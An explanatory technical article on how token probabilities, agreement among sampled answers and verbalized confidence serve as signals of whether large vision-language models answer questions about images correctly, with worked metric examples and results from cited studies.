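# Token probabilities and answer agreement as signals of what large vision-language models know

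## The question: when does a vision-language model know the answer?

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a program that takes an image and text as input and writes text. Some papers call these models VLMs, VLLMs or multimodal LLMs. Much of the research on them uses visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a question about an image. LVLMs get many such questions wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether an answer is right.

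A case in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* by Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) shows the difficulty. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open LVLM with about seven billion parameters, an image of a rocket on a floodlit launch pad and asked, "How many flights has this system launched?" They used two prompts, both of which asked the model to finish with the word "certain" or "uncertain". The first prompt told the model to analyse the question step by step. The response identified the rocket as the Saturn V of the Apollo programme, gave six crewed flights, and ended "Uncertain". The second prompt asked for a description of the image before the analysis. The response mentioned the bright lights and the likely night launch, named the Saturn V again, listed six missions, and ended "Certain".

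The answer key has "one". No account of the Saturn V gives a single flight, so the model probably misidentified the rocket from the start. Both responses contain the same error, yet the closing word flipped after the model added details (lights, time of day) that are irrelevant to how often a rocket has flown. Ding and colleagues chose this case to illustrate overconfidence, so it doesn't show how often such flips happen. But it does give a reason to look for evidence of confidence outside the model's closing remark.

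### How the model writes an answer

A large vision-language model (LVLM) joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. An LVLM usually has a text-only counterpart. For the three LVLMs that Ding and colleagues tested, the counterparts are Qwen2.5 (for Qwen2.5-VL), DeepSeek-MoE (for DeepSeek-VL2) and Vicuna-1.5 (for LLaVA-1.5). Both kinds of model produce text in the same way, so researchers could adapt confidence methods from text models with few changes.

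The language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities based on the extended text. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that ends the answer.

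These distributions can differ greatly between two sentences that sound equally fluent and confident. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a text model continuing "Lionel Messi is a". Messi probably appeared many times in the training text, so "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be nearly flat, because the model has no basis for favouring one profession over another. The decoding rule still picks a word, and the resulting statement is likely to be false.

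The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Studies commonly treat the result, called the greedy answer, as the model's answer to the question. It may not be the most probable complete answer, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations.

Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. Two runs on the same image and question can therefore give different answers.

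A setting called temperature controls how varied the samples are. It divides the scores by a number $T$ before the conversion into probabilities, so that token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature $T=1$, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T=0.5$, the first rises to 87% and the last falls to 2%, while at $T=2$ the three are 51%, 31% and 19%. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the probabilities as more diffuse at larger temperatures. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, which is why papers call greedy decoding "temperature 0". A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. To test answer agreement, Ding and colleagues generated one reference answer at temperature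 0, then ten samples at temperature 1.

### What counts as knowing

Researchers describe the aim in terms of a knowledge boundary, the line between the questions a model can answer correctly and those it cannot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, call this boundary "a rather vague concept". Nobody can inspect it directly, so all the studies approximate it with some form of correctness, comparing the model's answers with an answer key.

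The studies differ in how they decide whether a model knows an answer. Ding and colleagues mark each answer as right or wrong and check whether the model's confidence fits the mark. Chen and colleagues draw 30 samples per question, have a text model grade each one from 1 (wrong) to 5 (perfectly correct), and average the grades. They either apply a threshold to the average or keep it as a graded score. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) count a question as known if at least seven of ten samples are correct. If the greedy answer to a question is right but only six of ten samples are, the question counts as known by the first standard but not by the third. Whether a model "knows" an answer therefore depends partly on how the study defines knowing, so results from different studies need to be compared with some care.

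Correctness is also only a rough measure of knowledge. A lucky guess counts as knowledge, and a model that misreads the picture fails the question even if it could have recalled the fact. Deciding whether an error shows missing knowledge is a separate problem. Song and colleagues tried to reduce it by keeping only questions with clear images and precise answers, so that they could more safely attribute failures to a gap in what the model had learned.

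All of these labels depend on an answer key, which a user with a new photograph and a new question does not have. A confidence signal must therefore be computable from the model's behaviour alone.

### Two signals, and a third for comparison

Probabilistic confidence is a score computed from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. In the rocket case, it would depend on the probability the model gave to "six". The score takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

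Answer-consistency confidence is a score based on how much several sampled answers to the same question agree. In the rocket example, we could sample ten more answers and count how many also give six. This method needs only the text of the answers, but it requires running the model many times and deciding when two differently worded answers are the same.

To label questions as known, Chen and Song and their colleagues sample answers and count how many match the answer key. Answer-consistency confidence also uses samples, but counts how many match one another or the greedy answer. Ten samples that all wrongly give six flights would score full marks for consistency and zero for correctness.

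The "certain" and "uncertain" in the rocket case belong to a third kind, verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or as a number when asked. It is the easiest kind to obtain because it needs no probabilities or repeated runs, but it leans heavily towards "certain". Ding and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on Dyn-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. After the model answered, they asked it in a second turn whether it was sure. It answered only 19% of the questions correctly, and on 67% it gave a wrong answer and then called it certain.

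Models also seldom decline to answer without extra training or prompting. By Song and colleagues' 70% rule, 40% of their test questions were beyond LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before any extra training, the model correctly declined 1.8% of the whole test set, or 12.4% when the prompt included worked examples. Fine-tuning on refusals raised the 1.8% to 32.7%, but the share of questions answered correctly dropped from 45.8% to 34.4%. Reading a signal from an unmodified model avoids this drop in correct answers.

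A reliable signal would let a system decide when a user can trust its answer, when to abstain, and when to retrieve outside information before answering.

### Where the signals come from

Using probabilities as a measure of confidence is the older idea, and it comes from image classification. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible class, and the highest of these is its confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested whether this confidence matches accuracy. If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.8 are correct. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, was nearly calibrated on a standard set of images. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest this is partly because a large network soon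 classifies nearly all its training images correctly, after which training can still reduce the loss by raising the probabilities. They corrected this by again using a temperature, this time a constant fitted on separate data to lower the probabilities.

VQA adopted the same signal while its models were still classifiers that chose from a list of possible answers. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) let such models abstain whenever the top probability fell below a threshold. The best of them had an accuracy of over 70% on VQA v2, a widely used benchmark, but when only 1% of the answers given could be wrong, the models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. Even though each answer had a single probability, some wrong answers scored as high as correct ones, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the errors also excluded most of the correct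 answers. A separately trained component that judged the image, question and answer together raised the share of questions answered in one case from 6.8% to 15.6%.

An LVLM writes free text, so it has no single probability for "the answer". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that token probabilities describe wordings. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being unsure of the answer. They propose semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. It uses probabilities as well as samples, so it falls between the two signals.

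Agreement among samples was first used to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had text models reason through each problem many times and took a majority vote over the final answers. One problem was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles, while two sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the correct answer of 25 miles. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

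Wang and colleagues noticed, as a by-product, that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole solution, adjusted for its length. This gave 74.1% accuracy, practically the same as an unweighted vote, because the model had assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong. Those solutions were several sentences long, so the result may not carry over to VQA answers of one or two words.

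Manakul and colleagues used agreement between samples to detect invented facts, partly because outside users of ChatGPT could see only its text at the time, not its token probabilities. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages about people, sampled 20 more versions of each, and checked every sentence against those versions. The versions should agree where the model has learned the facts and differ where it is making things up. Token probabilities also separated true from false sentences fairly well in this test, but comparing samples did considerably better.

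For text models, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared probabilities with the confidence the models expressed in words, in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* They converted each measure into a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was correct, then counted how often the verdict was right. Probabilities were more accurate for all four models. For ChatGPT, the verdicts were right 67% of the time using probabilities and 53% using its stated confidence. Judging every answer wrong would have scored 58%, because ChatGPT was wrong that often. However, the researchers needed questions with known answers from the same dataset to choose the probability cut-off, and the best cut-off varied a good deal between datasets.

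*Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) soon extended the use of consistency to vision-language models that reveal only their text, to spot unreliable VQA answers. Chen and colleagues used their sampled scores to train a second model that decides when to search the web. On a mixture of question types, its graded version searched for about half of the questions and scored 39.9 out of 100, against 38.6 for searching every time and 34.4 for never searching. Unneeded retrieval can also lower scores substantially. On an image-captioning set, searching every time cut the score from 50.1 to 30.4.

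Ding and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the text-only comparison, then tested all three kinds of confidence on the same LVLMs. They reused much of the earlier "certain" or "uncertain" prompt. The models they tested have 7 to 16 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems in use.

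## How a confidence signal is tested

A confidence signal has two uses. It can rank answers, with correct ones scoring higher than wrong ones, so that a person can check the lowest-scoring answers first. It can also classify answers as "confident" if they score above a chosen threshold and "unconfident" otherwise. A score that ranks well will still classify poorly if the threshold is in the wrong place, so the two uses need separate measures.

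Suppose a model answers ten questions, and a confidence signal gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. In order of score, the results are:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The model is right four times out of ten.

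### Match rate

With a threshold in place, every answer falls into one of four cells: confident and correct ($TP$), confident and wrong ($FP$), unconfident and correct ($FN$), or unconfident and wrong ($TN$). Ding and colleagues define three measures from these counts, where $N$ is the number of questions:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{TP+TN}{N}, \quad \text{overconfidence} = \frac{FP}{N}, \quad \text{conservativeness} = \frac{FN}{N}$$

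They call the match rate "alignment". The three measures always add up to one.

A threshold of 0.75 makes answers 1 to 4 confident, and three of those are correct. Of the six unconfident answers, five are wrong. The match rate is (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8, with overconfidence and conservativeness both at 0.1. If we raise the threshold to 0.88, only answers 1 and 2 remain confident. The match rate is still (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8, but overconfidence falls to 0 and conservativeness rises to 0.2. The match rate is the same whether a threshold classes one wrong answer as confident or one more correct answer as unconfident.

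The match rate is also misleading when accuracy is low. If a model is right 10% of the time and we mark every answer as unconfident without looking at any signal, the verdict is correct for every wrong answer, so the match rate is 0.90. This always-unsure baseline equals the model's error rate. When Ding and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 that they didn't think its answer was right, the model called all its answers on Dyn-VQA uncertain. Its match rate was 0.90 because its accuracy was 10%.

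A useful signal may do no better than this baseline. Imagine 100 questions, ten of them answered correctly, and a signal that marks 12 answers as confident, of which six are correct. Half the confident answers are right, compared with a tenth of all answers, so the signal has found something real. But the match rate is (6 + 84)/100 = 0.90, the same as before. Subtracting the baseline from the match rate shows why:

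$$\frac{TP+TN}{N} - \frac{FP+TN}{N} = \frac{TP-FP}{N}$$

A signal beats the baseline only if more than half of the answers it marks as confident are correct, which is hard to achieve when accuracy is 10%. When accuracy is above 50%, marking every answer as confident is the better trivial rule, and its match rate equals the accuracy.

The match rate treats both kinds of wrong verdict as equally bad, but in practice they seldom are. Whitehead and colleagues considered users with visual impairments, who may be unable to check an answer about a photograph. Their measure, Effective Reliability, is the average score over all questions, with one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer. With $c = 1$, it equals the match rate minus the always-unsure baseline, and both thresholds in the example score 0.2. With $c = 10$, the 0.88 threshold still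 scores 0.2, but the 0.75 threshold drops to (3 − 10)/10 = −0.7.

### Ranking without a threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_c$ correct answers and $n_w$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

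where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Answers 1 and 2 each outrank all six wrong answers, answer 4 outranks five, and answer 7 outranks three. This gives 20 of 24 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does marking every answer as unconfident, because every pair is then a tie. AUROC therefore gives no credit for the trick that earned a match rate of 0.90.

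Ties matter most for answer-consistency confidence. Ding and colleagues compare ten samples with the reference answer, so their score can take only eleven values, from 0 to 10. If all ten samples match on 40 of 100 questions, no threshold can separate those 40 answers from one another.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how quickly errors disappear as the system rejects its least confident answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, plot the error rate of the remaining answers against the share rejected. They draw one curve for the signal and one for a perfect ranking, and compare both with random rejection, which leaves the error rate unchanged on average:

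$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the signal's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the perfect curve}}$$

In the example, random rejection keeps the error rate at 0.60. If we remove the lowest-scoring answers one at a time and average the error rate over the ten steps, from all ten answers down to one, we get 0.357. A perfect ranking would give 0.262. The PRR is (0.600 − 0.357)/(0.600 − 0.262), or about 0.72. A signal that tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones has a negative PRR.

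PRR depends much less on the model's accuracy than the match rate does, because it compares a signal with the best ranking possible for the same set of answers. Welch and colleagues chose it because they wanted to compare signals before and after a change that also affected accuracy.

### Coverage within an error budget

Someone running a system may prefer to ask how many questions it can answer without making too many mistakes. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Coverage at a 20% error budget is the largest coverage for which risk stays within 20%:

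$$\text{Cov@20} = \max_{\tau}\ \text{coverage}(\tau) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{risk}(\tau) \le 0.20$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. In the example, the system can accept two answers with no errors. With three its risk is 33%, with four it is 25%, and with five it is 40%. Risk never falls back to 20%, so Cov@20 is 0.2.

This coverage is low for a signal with an AUROC of 0.83 because one wrong answer has a score of 0.85. Coverage also depends heavily on accuracy. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, point out that a perfect ranking would accept all the correct answers and then as many wrong ones as the budget allows. If the accuracy is $a$ and the budget is $r$, its coverage is $a/(1-r)$, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or four correct answers and one wrong one. The signal reaches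 two-fifths of this possible coverage.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives a risk-coverage curve for 300 questions about videos. With no threshold, the system answered 98.7% of the questions with a risk of 23.6%. A threshold of 0.71 reduced coverage to 63.7% and risk to 9.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.83 changed almost nothing, but raising it to 0.92 reduced coverage to 17.3% and risk to 1.9%. The last risk figure is based on one wrong answer out of 52, so one more error would have doubled it. Estimating risk at very strict thresholds requires many more questions than at loose ones.

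Scoring is more complicated in VQA because a question may have several acceptable answers. VQA v2 has ten human answers per question, and a model's answer gets full credit if at least four people gave it and partial credit if one to three did. Whitehead and colleagues therefore compute risk as one minus the average credit on the questions the model answers.

Coverage at a fixed risk is a best-case figure, because researchers choose the threshold using the correct answers to the test questions themselves. A system in actual use doesn't have those answers.

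### Calibration is a different property

The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is expected calibration error (ECE). *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the common version, which sorts answers into ten bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|$$

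Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Ten answers are too few for ten bins, so the example uses two, split at 0.5. The seven answers in the upper bin have an average score of 0.764 and an accuracy of 0.571. The three in the lower bin have an average score of 0.30, and none is correct. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.193 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.225.

If we replace every score with 0.4, the model's overall accuracy, the ECE drops to zero because the average score matches the accuracy. But all the answers are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for deciding which answers to trust. If we instead give every correct answer 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.85, the ranking is perfect and a threshold of 0.9 separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, but the ECE is 0.49.

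This also happens with real models. When Welch and colleagues had the small model Gemma3-4B reason before naming a pet's breed, the ECE of its answer probabilities improved from 0.30 to 0.16, but their PRR fell from 0.50 to 0.20. ECE also requires a score that behaves like a probability, so perplexity, which starts at 1 and has no upper limit, must first be converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Seifi and colleagues report the Brier score alongside ECE because a constant confidence score can achieve the lowest ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the example, the original scores are informative and have a Brier score of 0.212, which is better than the constant 0.4's 0.240, even though their ECE is worse.

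Calibration is still useful because with a calibrated score, the threshold for answering can be calculated from how harmful an error is. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Without a calibrated score, the threshold has to be set using data.

### Fitting a threshold, and moving it

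Researchers need a threshold to decide whether a perplexity of 1.3, or seven matching samples out of ten, should count as confident. To choose it, they set aside some questions with known answers, compute the score for each, and look for the threshold that gives the highest match rate, the highest Effective Reliability, or a chosen share of errors caught. They then apply that threshold to the test questions.

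A threshold fitted this way depends on the kind of question used. A product of token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a threshold fitted on one-word answers would mark most full sentences as unconfident. Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that picks at random between two options will match its own reference answer in about half its samples, whereas random guesses at a person's name would rarely match. Five matches out of ten may therefore be a good sign on open questions but mean nothing on yes-or-no questions.

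Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured the effect on two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using questions without images. They fitted thresholds on 500 questions to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then checked what share the thresholds caught among 1,000 trivia questions. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the gap between target and result. These are the average gaps, in percentage points, for a score based on average token log-probability and one based on the similarity of sampled answers:

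| Threshold fitted on | Llama-3-8B, probability | Llama-3-8B, agreement | GPT-4o-mini, probability | GPT-4o-mini, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trivia set | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Other factual questions | 9.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| School mathematics | 10.3 | 16.9 | 4.9 | 14.2 |

Both signals can fail, but under different conditions. Llama's probability threshold was unreliable even when it was set on another group of factual questions, while the agreement thresholds failed only when they were set on mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini's probability threshold carried over well in every case. A different agreement score in the same test had a gap of at most 7 points, so the size of the problem also depends on how agreement is calculated.

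*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that uses token probabilities to estimate how much sampled answers would agree. The method was well calibrated on data like that used to fit it, but it did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, mixed ordinary VQA v2 questions with questions that people had written to make models fail. They report that thresholds chosen for a given risk on ordinary questions did not keep to that risk on the mixture. The ranking of answers by confidence also got worse, which a new threshold can't fix. When only a tenth of the questions were of the difficult kind, models using their own probabilities could answer fewer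 than 5% of questions at 1% risk, even with the best possible threshold.

Most comparisons fit a separate threshold for each dataset, as Ding and colleagues did when they used in-domain questions for both signals. Seifi and colleagues used a stricter protocol. They pooled up to 60 questions from each of five benchmarks, whose answers range from a single option number to several sentences. For each model and method, they chose the one threshold with the highest match rate on the pool and applied it to every benchmark.

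Under this protocol, methods that ranked answers well often gave inaccurate verdicts. On MMMU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the models averaged 45.8% accuracy, so the always-unsure baseline had a match rate of 0.54. A score based on token entropy had the best AUROC of any method, 0.72, but its match rate was only 0.56. Semantic entropy and its close variants, which compare sampled answers, had match rates between 0.48 and 0.51, below the baseline.

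The protocol is still easier than real use. The pooled questions come from the same benchmarks as the test questions, and Seifi and colleagues computed the final match rates on the full sets, including questions that had helped to fit the threshold. One benchmark has only 60 questions, so all of them could have been in the pool. The overlap probably changes the results little, because a single threshold can't be fitted to many individual answers. But none of these match rates measures performance on a kind of question that wasn't used to set the threshold.

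## Confidence from token probabilities

To get a confidence score from token probabilities, we record the probability of each token in the answer and combine these into one number, which we then compare with a threshold. The main choice is how to combine the probabilities.

### From tokens to a verdict

Software usually reports token probabilities as natural logarithms, called log probabilities or logprobs, because multiplying many small numbers soon gives a result too small for a computer to store accurately. A probability of 0.9 has a logprob of −0.105, and 0.8 has a logprob of −0.223. If the response also contains an explanation, the answer has to be separated from it before scoring. Welch and colleagues do this by asking for the answer in a fixed format and scoring only the tokens inside it.

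Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of an answer with $L$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The result is the model's probability of writing exactly this answer. Because it is a product, it tends to be low for long answers.

Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logprobs:

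$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means every token had a probability of 1, and higher values mean less confidence. Some studies use the inverse of perplexity, called length-normalized confidence, which ranks answers the same way.

Suppose a model gives one answer of two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and another of five tokens, each with probability 0.9:

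| Answer | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens (0.9, 0.8) | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Five tokens (0.9 each) | 0.59 | 1.11 |

Sequence probability ranks the two-token answer higher, but perplexity ranks the five-token answer higher. A system that accepts answers with a sequence probability of at least 0.65 would accept only the two-token answer, whereas one that requires a perplexity of at most 1.15 would accept only the five-token answer.

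Which ranking is better depends on the tokens. If the long answer is a five-digit electricity meter reading, one wrong digit makes it wrong, so the product is the more sensible score. But the product penalizes the model for words that hardly matter when the long answer is a sentence in which four of the five words are there only for grammar.

A simpler option is to use only the probability of the answer's first token. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) compared this with length-normalized confidence for four LVLMs on two VQA datasets. The first token alone had a lower AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by one to five percentage points. This is unsurprising for sentences that begin with "The", since that word is not specific to the answer, but a one-word answer may be only one token long.

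### Entropy of the next token

The scores above use only the probability of the token that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes account of the alternatives:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.8. The entropy is 0.50 if one other token has the remaining 0.2, and 1.10 if twenty tokens share it equally. Sequence probability and perplexity are the same in both cases.

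The answer with higher entropy isn't obviously the riskier one. In the first case the model has one serious alternative, while in the second it has a clear favourite and various unlikely options, some of which may be other ways to write the same thing. In practice the two kinds of score can perform almost equally well. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) tested both on seven LVLMs in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the average AUROC was 0.624 for the logarithm of perplexity and 0.627 for token entropy.

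An answer has one entropy value per token, so these also have to be combined. Mean token entropy is $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H_t$, and maximum token entropy is $\max_t H_t$. Suppose a ten-token answer has an entropy of 1.5 at one token, perhaps the name of a person in the picture, and 0.05 at the other nine. Its mean is 0.195 and its maximum is 1.5. If another answer has an entropy of 0.3 at every token, its mean and maximum are both 0.3. The first answer is then more certain than the second by the mean but much less certain by the maximum. The maximum is better at catching a single doubtful fact, but it can also be high just because a sentence could be phrased in two ways, which is more likely to happen somewhere in a long answer.

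### Averaging over samples

All these scores describe a single answer. Monte Carlo sequence entropy uses several. The model generates $K$ random samples, and the score is the average of their negative log probabilities:

$$H_{\text{MC}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y^{(k)} \mid x)$$

With enough samples, the average negative log probability of answers sampled from the model approaches the entropy of its distribution over complete answers. A length-normalized version divides each log probability by the number of tokens in that answer before averaging.

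This method samples repeatedly but never compares the samples with one another. Welch and colleagues point out that samples with different answers can still produce a low score if each has a high probability by itself. This problem is limited when the model answers directly, because the probabilities of different answers to the same question add up to at most one, so two conflicting answers can't both have a probability of 0.9. But length normalization weakens this protection. If three five-token answers each have a probability of 0.3, the plain score is about 1.20, while the normalized one is 0.24, the same as for a single token with a probability of 0.79. The plain score can also fail when the model reasons first, because the probability of each answer then depends on its own chain of reasoning.

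The score can also be high when the samples agree. If a model has ten equally likely ways of saying that a sofa is red, each has a probability of 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If it is split evenly between the one-word answers "red" and "blue", the score is only 0.69.

In tests by Mushtaq and colleagues, the length-normalized version did worse than the probability of a single answer in seven of eight cases. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from people who are blind or have low vision, its AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.42 for three of the four models, so it ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. They generated the answers by beam search, which looks for highly probable answers, so random sampling might give better results. Even so, a method that has to generate several answers per question should do better than one that needs only a single answer.

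### Where the scores go wrong

Some of the problems lie in the probabilities themselves, so changing the formula can't fix them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a model divides its probability among different wordings, and this happens even with one-word answers. Suppose a model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.45 and "couch" 0.40. The total probability for the object is 0.85, but the confidence score for "sofa" is 0.45. Perplexity doesn't help, since the answer may be only one token long.

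Longer answers have the opposite problem, because predictable words can hide an uncertain one. Mushtaq and colleagues give the example "The man is looking up", where only "up" responds to the question. Suppose the first four words have a probability of 0.98 each and "up" has 0.5. The answer's perplexity is then 1.17, slightly better than that of the two-token answer above, whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the model had written only "up", the perplexity would have been 2.0. The four predictable words make the answer look far more certain, even though the model is no surer of where the man is looking.

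In vision-language models specifically, a token may be probable because of patterns learned from text, with little support from the image. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a picture of a blue orange and the question "what color is the orange?" A model may answer "orange" with high confidence because people usually describe oranges that way in writing. The probability is conditional on both the image and the question, but we can't tell from the number alone how much the image contributed.

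Hoche and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the same answer with and without the image on OK-VQA. The representations changed more for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones, so dependence on the image carries some information about whether an answer is right.

### Weighting tokens by the image

Researchers working on text models had already tried to correct for wording and filler. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) takes the most probable alternatives to each token and uses a separate language model to identify which would change the meaning. Alternatives that mean the same thing, such as "couch" for "sofa", do not reduce confidence. Token-SAR removes each token in turn and gives it more weight if its removal changes the meaning of the answer.

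Hoche and colleagues propose weighting tokens by their dependence on the image instead. They call the method Visual-Grounded Token UQ (VIG-TUQ), where UQ stands for uncertainty quantification. It needs no training of the model and works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, and the method records the entropy $H_t$ of each token.
2. The model processes the same answer again without the image. For each token, the method measures how far the next-token distribution has moved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
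3. The method also reads how much attention the model paid to the image while predicting each token. Attention weights are internal numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given layer.
4. It divides both measures by their totals over the answer, giving each token a share $S^{\text{div}}_t$ of the divergence and a share $S^{\text{att}}_t$ of the attention.

The final score is a weighted sum of the entropies:

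$$\text{VIG-TUQ} = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(\alpha_{\text{div}}\, S^{\text{div}}_t + \alpha_{\text{att}}\, S^{\text{att}}_t\right) H_t$$

The constants $\alpha_{\text{div}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{att}}$ set how much each measure counts. In "The man is looking up", the token "up" should depend most on the image, so its entropy should count for more than that of "The".

Hoche and colleagues compared the methods on OK-VQA, VizWiz, VQA-RAD (questions about medical scans) and AdVQA (questions that people wrote to make models fail). The table shows the AUROC averaged over seven models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The last column gives the average time to generate and score an answer on OK-VQA. The last two rows, semantic entropy and Kernel Language Entropy, are methods that compare several sampled answers. Kernel Language Entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between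 meanings.

| Method | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| Token-SAR | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.564 | 1.56 |
| CCP | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.631 | 3.35 |
| VIG-TUQ | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 4.69 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.656 | 0.646 | 5.68 |

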